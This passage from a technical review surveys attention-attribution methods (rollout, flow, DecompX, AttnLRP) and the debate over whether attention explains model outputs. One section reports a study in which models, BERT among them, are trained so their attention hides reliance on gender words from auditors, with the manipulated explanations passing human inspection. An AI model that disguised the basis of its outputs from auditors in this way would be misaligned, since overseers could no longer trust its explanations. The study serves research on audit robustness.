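*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) learns one weight per head in newer models, without human labels, by removing parts of the text and observing how the output changes. A simpler compromise is to select a few heads and average only those. *Contextualized Sequence Likelihood* (2024) did this with about ten heads to estimate whether a model's answers were correct. Averaging them worked better than using the mean of all heads or the single best head.

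## Do last-layer weights still refer to the words of the input?

Strictly, last-layer weights refer to positions, not words. In BERT, a simple classifier can usually still tell which word a position started with, but by the last layer that word is only part of the hidden state. A large weight from "Dylan" to "is" in layer 12 therefore falls on a mixture of the whole sentence. This may be good enough for extracting a stated fact, because the search only needs the weight to point to the right word. To explain an answer, we'd have to trace the weights back to the input. The best-known of several proposed methods for doing this, attention rollout, did worse than plain last-layer weights in a recent test on a language model.

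### How much of a word is left at its position?

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the mixing in BERT-base on 408 short texts with an average of 58 tokens. They calculated how strongly each hidden state reacts to a tiny change in each token's starting vector. If *e*j is the hidden state at position *j* in layer *l* and *x*i is the starting vector of token *i*, the contribution of token *i* is its share of the total reaction:

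$$c_{ij}^{\,l} = \frac{\left\lVert \partial e_j^{\,l} / \partial x_i \right\rVert}{\sum_k \left\lVert \partial e_j^{\,l} / \partial x_k \right\rVert}$$

The median contribution of a token to its own position was 30.6% after layer 1, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. An even split among 58 tokens would give each 1.7%, so the original token's contribution after layer 12 is still about six times an even share. The original token is usually the largest contributor, although in the last two layers another token contributed more in 30% of cases. Most of the context came from nearby words, even in deep layers.

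These shares measure how sensitive a hidden state is to the input words, not what information it contains. In a second experiment, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from hidden states back to starting vectors and then looked for the closest token in the same text. This method recovered the right token for 93% of last-layer hidden states, so a hidden state can depend mostly on its context and still identify the word at its position.

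For MAMA, the 93% supports labelling a position with the word that stands there, but it doesn't show why a position receives a large weight. By layer 12, the hidden state at "is" may contain information from "songwriter", and "Dylan" may attend to "is" for that information.

### Different weights can give the same output

Brunner and colleagues also proved that an attention head's output doesn't always determine its weights. For example, if a head's values are single numbers and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3, weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2, so nothing later in the model could distinguish between the two sets of weights.

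In general, let *A* be the head's attention map and *T* the matrix whose rows are the vectors that the head can carry over from each token. The head's output is *AT*. The rank of *T* (the number of independent directions among its rows) can't exceed the length of the value vectors, *d*v. If the text has more tokens than that, some changes *Ã* to the map cancel out:

$$\tilde{A}\,T = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad (A + \tilde{A})\,T = A\,T$$

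The new weights must also be positive and add up to 1. Fixing the sum removes one more dimension, and a small enough change keeps all the weights positive. Alternative weights therefore exist for any text with at least *d*v + 2 tokens (66 in BERT-base). With 128 tokens, the weights from each token can change in at least 63 independent directions without affecting the output.

The proof has limited relevance to MAMA, because MAMA processes one sentence at a time and few sentences have 66 tokens. The model also computes a single set of weights, which anyone can read directly. The proof shows that in longer texts, part of the pattern in those weights has no effect. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the analysis covers only the step after softmax. Queries and keys produce the weights, and the paper finds that the size of the key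 vectors also affects whether the weights are identifiable.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part of the weights that doesn't affect a head's output, and call the rest effective attention. In the example with three tokens, both sets of weights have the same effective attention, about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers don't add up to 1, so they aren't shares, and in other cases some can be negative. In BERT-base, effective attention was identical to the raw weights for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the two diverged as texts got longer. On Clark and colleagues' Wikipedia passages, the middle-layer peak in attention to [SEP] disappeared in effective attention, so most of it had no effect on the heads' output.

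### Rollout and flow trace weights back to the input

Effective attention still describes a single layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to combine the maps of all layers, which they call attention rollout and attention flow. Suppose a GPT-type model has two layers, and we've averaged the heads in each. For three tokens, the weights are:

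| Weights from | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Token 2 | (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Token 3 | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) |

In layer 2, the third token's attention weight on position 2 is 0.7. But in layer 1, token 1 had a weight of 0.8 in the mixture at position 2, so some of that 0.7 should count towards token 1.

Rollout does this by multiplying the maps. It first accounts for the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema give the old hidden state and the heads' output equal weight, so each map *A* becomes half *A* and half the identity matrix *I*:

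$$\hat{A}_l = \tfrac{1}{2}A_l + \tfrac{1}{2}I \qquad\qquad R_l = \hat{A}_l\,R_{l-1}, \quad R_0 = I$$

The third token's weights in layer 2 become (0.05, 0.35, 0.6). The rows of layer 1 become (1, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9). The rollout for the third token is then:

$$0.05\,(1, 0, 0) + 0.35\,(0.4, 0.6, 0) + 0.6\,(0.05, 0.05, 0.9) = (0.22, 0.24, 0.54)$$

Attention flow treats the same adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, and an input token's score is the largest total flow that can reach it. For token 1, the routes through positions 1, 2 and 3 carry 0.05, 0.35 and 0.05, for a total of 0.45. Attention flow calculates each token's score separately, so the scores can add up to more than 1.

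| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Mean of both layers | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Product without residual | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Rollout | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Each of the three tokens ranks first under at least one method. Including the residual makes the biggest difference, changing the top token from token 1 in the product to token 3 in rollout. But the equal split is a modelling choice. In a real model, the heads' output may be much smaller or larger than the old hidden state, and the ratio can vary between layers and tokens.

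#### Better than raw weights in a small model

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a transformer with six layers, which they had trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model needs "key" and should ignore "cabinets". They replaced one token at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Then they compared the ranking of the tokens by this change with the ranking by attention from the [CLS] token, on 2,000 sentences (1 would be perfect agreement):

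| Layer | Raw weights | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

At the last layer, rollout and flow agree with the test much better than raw weights do. But the raw weights of the first layer, where each position still holds only its own word, agree with it almost as well as rollout through all six layers does. This supports the view that mixing makes the later weights misleading, although it also means finding the important word in this small model didn't require rollout.

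The advantage nearly vanished on a DistilBERT model (a smaller version of BERT) trained further to classify the sentiment of film reviews. Abnar and Zuidema compared its attention scores with gradients on 100 examples. At the last layer, the correlations were 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

#### Why rollout favours the first token in GPT-type models

Abnar and Zuidema warn that both methods are biased towards early tokens in models that only attend backwards, and that users should correct for this first. The bias arises because the first token can attend only to itself. In the example, its row is always (1, 0, 0), so any weight that reaches it stays there.

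Attention sinks make this much worse. In layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2, an average of 56% of the attention weight goes to the first token. If every later token put that share on the first token, rollout would move 28% of the remaining weight to it in each layer. After eight layers, only about 7% (0.72⁸) would be left for all the other tokens.

Rollout scores can therefore look very different from simple averages. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can help explain closed ones, rollout was almost uncorrelated with mean and maximum attention (*r*² of at most 0.054). The mean and maximum agreed fairly well with each other (about 0.67 to 0.96). *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) adapts flow to models that generate text. Flow is slow on long texts because the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square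 for rollout.

### A large weight on a small vector

Rollout and flow also assume that equal weights move equal amounts of information. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) dropped this assumption. A head adds α*ij* *f*(*x*j) to token *i*, where *x*j is the hidden state of token *j* and *f*(*x*j) is the vector that the head can carry over from it. They therefore multiply the weight by the length of that vector:

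$$\left\lVert \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j) \right\rVert = \alpha_{ij}\,\left\lVert f(x_j) \right\rVert$$

For example, if a head gives a weight of 0.9 to [SEP] and 0.1 to "songwriter", and their vectors have lengths of 0.5 and 5, multiplying weight by length gives 0.45 for [SEP] and 0.50 for "songwriter". The word contributes slightly more than [SEP], even though its weight is only a ninth as large.

BERT-base behaves much like this. Kobayashi and colleagues applied their measure to the passages Clark and colleagues had used, and found that [SEP] contributed little despite its large share of the attention. The more weight [SEP] received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation was weaker for [CLS] (−0.34) and for commas and full stops (−0.25), and close to zero for other tokens (−0.06). This is good evidence that attending to [SEP] is a way for a head to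 do nothing. It is more direct than the evidence from effective attention because it also applies to short texts.

Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), whereas the attention weights had almost no relation to word frequency. This correction may not help MAMA. It should reduce interference from [SEP] and commas, but it could also reduce the weight on "is" and "of", which are very common and are often the relation words that the search needs to find.

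The length of a vector leaves out its direction, so two long vectors that point in opposite directions each count as a large contribution even though they cancel out. The measure also covers only one layer at a time, so *x*j is still a mixture. The later methods GlobEnc and ALTI combined improved versions of the measure with rollout.

### Following each word's share through the whole model

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, argue that rollout loses information because it reduces each vector to a single number at every layer. Their method keeps the vectors. It splits every hidden state into one part for each of the *N* input tokens and passes the parts through the model separately:

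$$x_i^{\,l} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} x_{i \leftarrow k}^{\,l}$$

The attention heads are easy to handle because, once the weights are known, a head only multiplies and adds. The feed-forward block is harder because it has a non-linear function. DecompX replaces that function with a straight line through zero that gives the right output for the actual input. Suppose a unit in the block receives 3 from "Dylan" and −1 from "is", and the function turns the total of 2 into 1.95. DecompX multiplies both parts by 0.977, which gives about 2.93 and −0.98. The parts still add up to 1.95, but the split between the two words is an approximation.

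Once DecompX reaches the final classifier, it gives each token a positive or negative contribution to each possible answer. Modarressi and colleagues compared it with ALTI and GlobEnc on BERT-base by masking the tokens each method ranked highest. On film-review sentences, average accuracy fell to 40.8% with DecompX, 57.7% with ALTI and 67.1% with GlobEnc. A lower figure means the method found more of the words the model relied on. Leaving the classifier out of DecompX hurt its results most, more than leaving out the feed-forward blocks.

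DecompX treats the attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out a word's effect on those weights. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) includes this effect. It uses a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the score of an answer and distributes it backwards through the model. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to a sum with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. Where a head multiplies a weight by a value, AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to each. The weight's half then passes back through softmax to the queries and keys. An earlier version, CP-LRP, gives all the relevance to the value.

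The methods cover different parts of the calculation:

| Method | Earlier layers | Values | Feed-forward blocks | Queries and keys | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weights | No | No | No | No | No |
| Effective attention | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Rollout and flow | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Weight × vector length | No | Length only | No | No | No |
| DecompX | Yes | Yes | Approximately | No | Yes |
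| CP-LRP | Yes | Yes | Approximately | No | Yes |
| AttnLRP | Yes | Yes | Approximately | Approximately | Yes |

AttnLRP isn't complete either. Its softmax rule loses some relevance because softmax gives equal weights even when all its inputs are zero. *Revisiting LRP* points out that LRP methods for transformers have ignored each token's position, and proposes including it.

### Which method is most faithful?

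Achtibat and colleagues tested their method, AttnLRP, on Llama 2-7B by removing tokens in order of relevance and, separately, in reverse order. The score is the gap between the two results, and a better ranking produces a larger gap. For predicting the next word in Wikipedia texts, AttnLRP scored 10.93, CP-LRP 7.85 and a random ranking −0.07. Rollout scored −3.49, worse than the random ranking.

However, AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP depends on the test. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) masked one token at a time in BERT and correlated the effects with each method's scores. On film-review sentences, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.08 for rollout. On longer reviews, the two LRP methods were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The paper traces much of AttnLRP's error to its softmax rule, particularly in middle and later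 layers.

They also show that the relevances from AttnLRP's rule for products depend on the order of multiplication. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the rule gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12 if the program multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. The result is 24 either way, so the difference in relevances can't reflect what the function does.

The best method also varies between models. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how often each method ranked the subject of a sentence among the two most relevant tokens when a model chose between a singular and a plural verb. On Llama-3.2-3B, AttnLRP did best with 88.5%, followed by the version of LRP that treats attention weights as fixed (74.7%) and ALTI-Logit, a successor to ALTI (61.4%). On GPT-2 XL, ALTI-Logit did best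 with 88.5%, followed by LRP with fixed attention weights (82.3%) and AttnLRP (77.9%). Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the order reversed. Their test assumes that the models rely on the subject, so it partly measures how plausible the explanations are.

More recent results are also mixed. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) assigned credit to heads and feed-forward blocks instead of words, and found that AttnLRP performed similarly to gradient methods but worse than a method that learns its scores. In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), LRP with AttnLRP's rules performed much better than rollout, but the models process gene data rather than language. None of these studies compares AttnLRP with DecompX.

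The most useful recent comparison for choosing layers comes from Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*. They tested last-layer attention, mean attention and rollout side by side on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the weights from the last token. They erased the highest-ranked tokens and measured how much probability the right answer kept, then did the same while keeping only those tokens. The score is the second result minus the first, so higher is better:

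| Method | Recalling facts | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.6 | 60.1 | 11.9 |
| Mean attention over layers | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Integrated gradients averages a model's sensitivity over many versions of the input, and *DePass* (2025) splits hidden states by input token, much as DecompX does. The last row is Jantsch and colleagues' own method, which, like AttnLRP, works backwards from the answer through values, queries and keys. It scores best here, but its developers designed the test. Erasing tokens also creates unnatural inputs, which may affect some methods more than others.

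Rollout traces the mixing that last-layer attention ignores, but in this model it does worse than last-layer attention on all three tasks, and worse than chance on recalling facts. The bias towards early tokens is a likely reason, though Jantsch and colleagues don't test this.

The last layer has no clear advantage over the mean either. Jantsch and colleagues found the two almost equal for recalling facts and for film reviews, but the mean was 12 points better when the answer was in a passage. That task is closest to Wang and colleagues' setting, where the text states the fact, yet Wang and colleagues found that the last layer did better with BERT. Both results can be true because Jantsch and colleagues measured which words the model needed for its answer, while Wang and colleagues counted correct triples.

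## Does attention explain why a model gave its answer?

Attention weights are at best a rough guide to why a model gave its answer. Researchers have argued about this since 2019, mostly using evidence from text classifiers simpler than transformers. In those classifiers, very different weights can lead to the same answer, and a model can be trained so that its weights don't show which words it uses. The weights still contain some information about which words matter. Explaining a transformer's answer this way also requires choosing layers and heads, and few studies have compared the options.

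### One weight per word

Most of the early experiments used a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a hidden state *h*t for each word *t*. A single attention layer on top gives every word a weight α*t*, and the classifier decides from the weighted average:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right)$$

Here θ is a learned vector, and σ turns the score into a probability. Each word has only one weight, so there is no need to choose a layer or combine heads. The attention layer also has no residual connection around it, so everything the classifier receives has been weighted by attention. In these respects, attention should be easier to interpret here than in a transformer.

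### Different weights, same answer

Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain an answer, they should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and changing the weights should change the answer.

For the first test, they compared the ranking of words by attention with two other rankings. One used gradients, and the other used the change in the output after leaving a word out. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They also tested a simpler model in which each hidden state depends only on its own word. Where the table gives a range, the two classes had different averages:

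| Task | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leaving words out | Model without context, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews: positive or negative? | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hospital records: diabetes or not? | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Hospital records: which type of anaemia? | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Online posts: baseball or hockey? | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
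| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

A τ of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on about 69% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement is much higher in the model without context. This suggests that the recurrent network lowers agreement by mixing other words into each hidden state before the attention layer weights it.

On all but one dataset, word importance scores from gradients and from leaving words out agreed better with each other than with attention. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients aren't a ground truth, and that a long text contains many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leaving words out.

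For the second test, they kept the trained model and its hidden states fixed and changed only the weights. First they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. Then they searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while leaving the output almost unchanged. For one alternative set of weights α̃, the search is:

$$\max_{\tilde{\alpha}}\; \text{JSD}(\tilde{\alpha}, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left|\hat{y}(\tilde{\alpha}) - \hat{y}(\alpha)\right| \le 0.01$$

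JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the originals was close to this maximum. In one film review, the original weights favoured "waste", and the model gave a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. The probability was still 0.01 with weights that favoured "was" instead, and shuffling the weights changed it by a median of only 0.006.

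Suppose the recurrent network has passed the information that the review is negative from "waste" to its neighbours, so that the hidden states at "waste" and "was" both have a score of −4.6. Any split of the attention weight between them gives an average of −4.6, which σ turns into the same prediction, 0.01.

However, when the model detected diabetes, changing the attention weights usually changed the answer, probably because a few words in the patient's record are strong evidence of the disease.

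### Removing the words with the largest weights

In an independent study, *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set an easier standard. They asked only whether the weights show which hidden states matter to the classifier, regardless of which words those states came from. Their models sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

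Some of the models use attention first to combine words into sentences, and then sentences into a text. On questions from Yahoo Answers, removing the sentence with the largest weight changed the predicted topic in 9.2% of cases, compared with 1.8% for a random sentence, so a large weight was a sign of importance. But in about 90% of cases, neither removal changed the prediction. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences may reveal the topic, so the model can do without any one of them.

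They then removed items in order of attention weight until the prediction changed. This usually took fewer removals than a random order, but ranking the items by gradient often took fewer still. In each of the 16 models that mixed context into the hidden states, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. When a recurrent network fed attention over individual words, they often had to remove a large share of the text to change the prediction, and an explanation that needs hundreds of words isn't much use even if it's correct.

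Predictions changed sooner in models that mixed information only from nearby words, and soonest in models without any mixing. In those models, attention was about as good a guide as gradients, or better. So two studies with different tests found that attention weights are more informative about words when the hidden states contain little context.

### "An explanation; not the explanation"

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but rejected their argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without changing the part of the model that computes them, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. The long film reviews average 179 words, and their weights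 only have to produce one number, so many combinations of weights can produce it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, again on BiLSTMs. The first replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. On two news tasks, F1 fell by less than one point. If a model doesn't need attention, we can't learn much from its attention weights, so they dropped both tasks. One was the baseball-or-hockey task, which has the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's results.

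The second test was to retrain the model from eight random starting points and see how much the attention weights vary anyway. They hardly varied for single sentences from film reviews but varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes it less surprising that Jain and Wallace could find different weights for those patients.

The third test used the weights to guide a simpler network that processes every word separately. If the weights single out informative words, they should help this network too. The fourth trained an entire adversarial model, *a*, to copy the original model's predictions while using different weights. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, was:

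$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

TVD measures the difference between its predictions and those of the original model *b*, KL measures the difference between their weights, and a larger λ pushes the weights further apart. The F1 scores were:

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
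| BiLSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

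The simple network did better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights aren't arbitrary. It mostly did poorly with the adversary's weights, and on both film-review tasks it did worse with them than with equal weights.

But the adversarial models did exist, as Jain and Wallace had suspected. On long reviews, one reached an F1 of 0.906 with attention weights clearly different from the original ones (a JSD of 0.405). Another scored 0.885 with weights that had almost no overlap with the originals (a JSD of 0.691). Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say this should worry anyone who expects attention to give the only faithful explanation of a prediction.

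The test with the simple network also has a limitation that the paper doesn't discuss. An adversarial BiLSTM may move the information from "waste" to a neighbouring word and attend to it there. Its weights would then correctly show which hidden states it uses, but they would emphasise the wrong word in a network that receives each word separately. The test therefore shows whether weights point to informative words, not whether they show what the model relied on.

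### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered someone who wants to mislead an auditor. They chose words that a model needs for its task, such as "she" or "Mr.", and added a penalty for attending to them:

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\left(1 - \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} \alpha_i\right)$$

The sum is the total attention weight on the chosen words *I*. With λ = 1, the penalty is 2.3 if those words receive 90% of the attention and close to 0 if they receive almost none.

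Unlike the three earlier studies, this one included BERT. Pruthi and colleagues blocked attention between the chosen words and the rest of the text, so that only [CLS], from which BERT makes its decision, could attend to both. They then penalised the attention from [CLS] to the chosen words. All figures are percentages, and the weights are the shares that [CLS] gave the chosen words in total:

| | Physician or surgeon? | Man or woman? | Positive or negative review? |
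|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the chosen words | 95.0 | 72.8 | 50.4 |
| Accuracy, normal training | 97.2 | 100 | 90.8 |
| Weight, mean over heads | 13.9 | 80.8 | 59.0 |
| Weight, maximum over heads | 99.7 | 99.7 | 96.2 |
| Accuracy, trained with the penalty | 97.2 | 99.9 | 90.9 |
| Weight with the penalty, mean over heads | 0.01 | below 0.001 | below 0.01 |

BERT kept its accuracy even when its attention to the words needed for the task fell to nearly zero. In the third task, those words were the whole review and the rest of the text was an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, so the model couldn't have scored 90.9% without using the review.

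How an auditor combines the attention heads also affects how much a normally trained model appears to rely on gender. In the occupation task, an auditor who averages the heads would find 13.9% of the attention weight on gender words, while one who takes the maximum would find 99.7% for the same model. But someone who wants to hide this reliance can defeat both methods, because penalising the maximum worked as well as penalising the mean.

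Pruthi and colleagues worked out how the smaller models identified gender while giving gender words little attention. After they set the remaining weights on those words to zero, a BiLSTM still identified the gender in over 99% of biographies, so it must have moved the information to neighbouring words. A model without context couldn't do this, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. It had learned much longer vectors for the gender words, which made up for their small weights. The researchers don't explain how BERT identified gender, or say whether the penalty covered all 12 layers. If it didn't, [CLS] could have collected the information in a layer without the penalty.

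They also showed explanations from BiLSTMs to three graduate students. With normal attention, the students thought that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated weights, the figure was 0%, although that model relied on gender too. The students still rated the manipulated explanations 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the originals. The sample was tiny, but the ratings show that a manipulated explanation doesn't have to look suspicious.

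This shows that attention can't serve as proof in an audit if the developer has a reason to hide something, though it doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading attention weights.

### What would count as a faithful explanation?

The two sides partly disagree because they use different standards. For Wiegreffe and Pinter, plausible explanations have their uses, and other possible explanations don't count against them. Jain and Wallace wanted faithful ones. Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness, and each of them is open to question:

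| Assumption | Test that relies on it | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way | Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial model | Two models can reach the same answers by different routes |
| A model reasons similarly whenever its inputs and outputs are similar | Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for each text | The model never produces these weights itself |
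| Each part of the input contributes independently | Serrano and Smith's removals | Two words may say the same thing, so removing either has no effect |

Jacovi and Goldberg describe the assumptions without endorsing them. Most of the problems in the last column come from the experiments. The tests still have some value despite these problems, but no single test can settle whether attention is faithful.

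Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, find that people who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input tokens mattered most, and that the explanation is usually meant for model developers. For that purpose, they see no compelling reason to prefer attention to saliency methods, which estimate each input's effect on the output directly, for example with gradients. Saliency methods are a sensible default, but in Jantsch and colleagues' test on Llama, mean attention over layers did better than integrated gradients, which is a saliency method.

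Bibal, Cardon and colleagues surveyed the debate in *Is Attention Explanation?* (2022). According to Lopardo and colleagues, the survey concludes that how useful attention is as an explanation depends heavily on the task. Lopardo and colleagues add that neither side has definitive theoretical support, because the main arguments rest on experiments.

There are also theoretical arguments against using attention as an explanation, such as the proof that different weights can give the same output. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, say that these formal arguments are incorrect. They isolate the part of the weights that affects the output, which they call efficient attention, and report that it gives minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for a model's output on tasks that need context. Their weights still add up to 1, unlike those in the effective attention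 that Brunner and colleagues proposed. Their defence applies only to the corrected weights, so someone reading the raw attention maps can't rely on it.

Another response is to design models whose attention is easier to interpret. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, lists several attempts, including training with human-written reasons. In *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting*, Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that predicts which laws apply to a court case and presents the sentences with the most attention as its reasons. It turns each sentence into a vector separately before applying attention, so each weight refers to one sentence alone, without the mixing that made attention hard to interpret in the recurrent models. Pawar and colleagues still tested the explanations, as Jacovi and Goldberg recommend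 for any model meant to be interpretable by design.

### What carries over to transformers?

For recurrent classifiers, the critics showed that attention weights don't reliably rank the importance of the words or hidden states behind a prediction, and that very different weights can produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights still pick out useful words, and that changing the weights separately for each text overstates how freely a trained model could change them. Pruthi and colleagues showed that a developer can deliberately make the weights misleading. These findings are compatible because attention weights can contain real information and still explain a particular answer poorly.

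The problem of mixing should carry over to transformers. Brunner and colleagues found that by BERT's last layer, a hidden state depends mostly on tokens other than its own. In the recurrent models, attention was a better guide when there was less mixing, so the mixing in BERT is a reason to distrust last-layer weights as explanations. This is an argument by analogy, though, because the 2019 experiments didn't compare the layers of a transformer. Serrano and Smith also warn that models with several heads or with attention in lower layers might behave differently.

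The finding that equal or shuffled weights barely change the output probably doesn't carry over from recurrent networks to transformers. A recurrent network has already moved information between words by the time its attention layer combines them. In a transformer, attention is the only way to move information between positions, so the weights as a whole matter much more. BERT-large, for instance, became far worse at answering questions when Guan and colleagues forced some of its heads to weight all tokens equally. Although a model needs its attention heads, the largest weight in one of them doesn't necessarily explain an answer.

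The tasks also differ, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, while many different attention weights can produce the same output in a classifier with only two possible outputs. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that Jain and Wallace found it harder to change the weights without changing the output when the model had to find an answer in a news article. That task is closer to using a fact stated in a prompt.

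### Last step or average of all steps?

Sydorova, Poerner and Roth (2019), in *Interpretable Question Answering on Knowledge Bases and Text*, compared last-step and averaged attention directly, as explanations of a model's answers. Their model was a memory network, which answers questions such as "Chicago is the third most populous city in ___" by searching a supplied set of database facts and sentences. It searches the set three times, and each search, or hop, adds what it found to the query for the next one. The weights at hop *j* are:

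$$\alpha^{(j)} = \text{softmax}(K c_{j-1})$$

Each row of *K* is the key of one fact, and *c*j−1 is the query after the previous hop. *K* doesn't change between hops, so a weight refers to the same fact at every hop. In a transformer, each layer computes its keys from new hidden states, which contain more and more context. Averaging over hops is therefore easier to justify than averaging over layers.

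To test the explanations, Sydorova and colleagues mixed in fake facts, which they made by taking the facts for another question and swapping the names. They checked that the model couldn't answer from the fake facts alone. If it still gave the right answer, a good explanation should rank a real fact first. For 2,661 questions, this happened in the following shares of cases:

| Method | Real fact ranked first |
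|---|---|
| Random choice | 55% |
| Attention at the first hop | 69% |
| Mean attention over the three hops | 78% |
| Attention at the last hop | 80% |
| LIME | 85% |
| Removing one fact at a time | 97% |

LIME removes many random combinations of facts and fits a simple model to the effects. The last hop beat the mean by only 35 questions, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.06). Simply removing facts worked much better than either, which supports Bastings and Filippova's advice.

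In a second experiment, 25 people compared explanations from this model and a weaker one that had given the same answer. With averaged attention, 49.5% of the votes went to the weaker model's facts and only 19.5% to the better model's. When the explanations came from removing facts, the better model was slightly ahead, by 16.5% to 10.5%, but most people couldn't decide. In 120 of these 200 comparisons, both models had the same top five facts. Sydorova and colleagues didn't show people the weights from the last hop, so the votes can't be used to judge whether the last hop is better than the mean. The votes also measure how plausible the explanations are, not how faithful.

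Jantsch and colleagues' results for Llama are more relevant to transformers, and in them the mean across layers did about as well as the last layer or better. So in both comparisons, the last step or layer lacked the kind of advantage for explaining answers that Wang and colleagues reported for extracting facts.

### Does behaviour change when attention moves?

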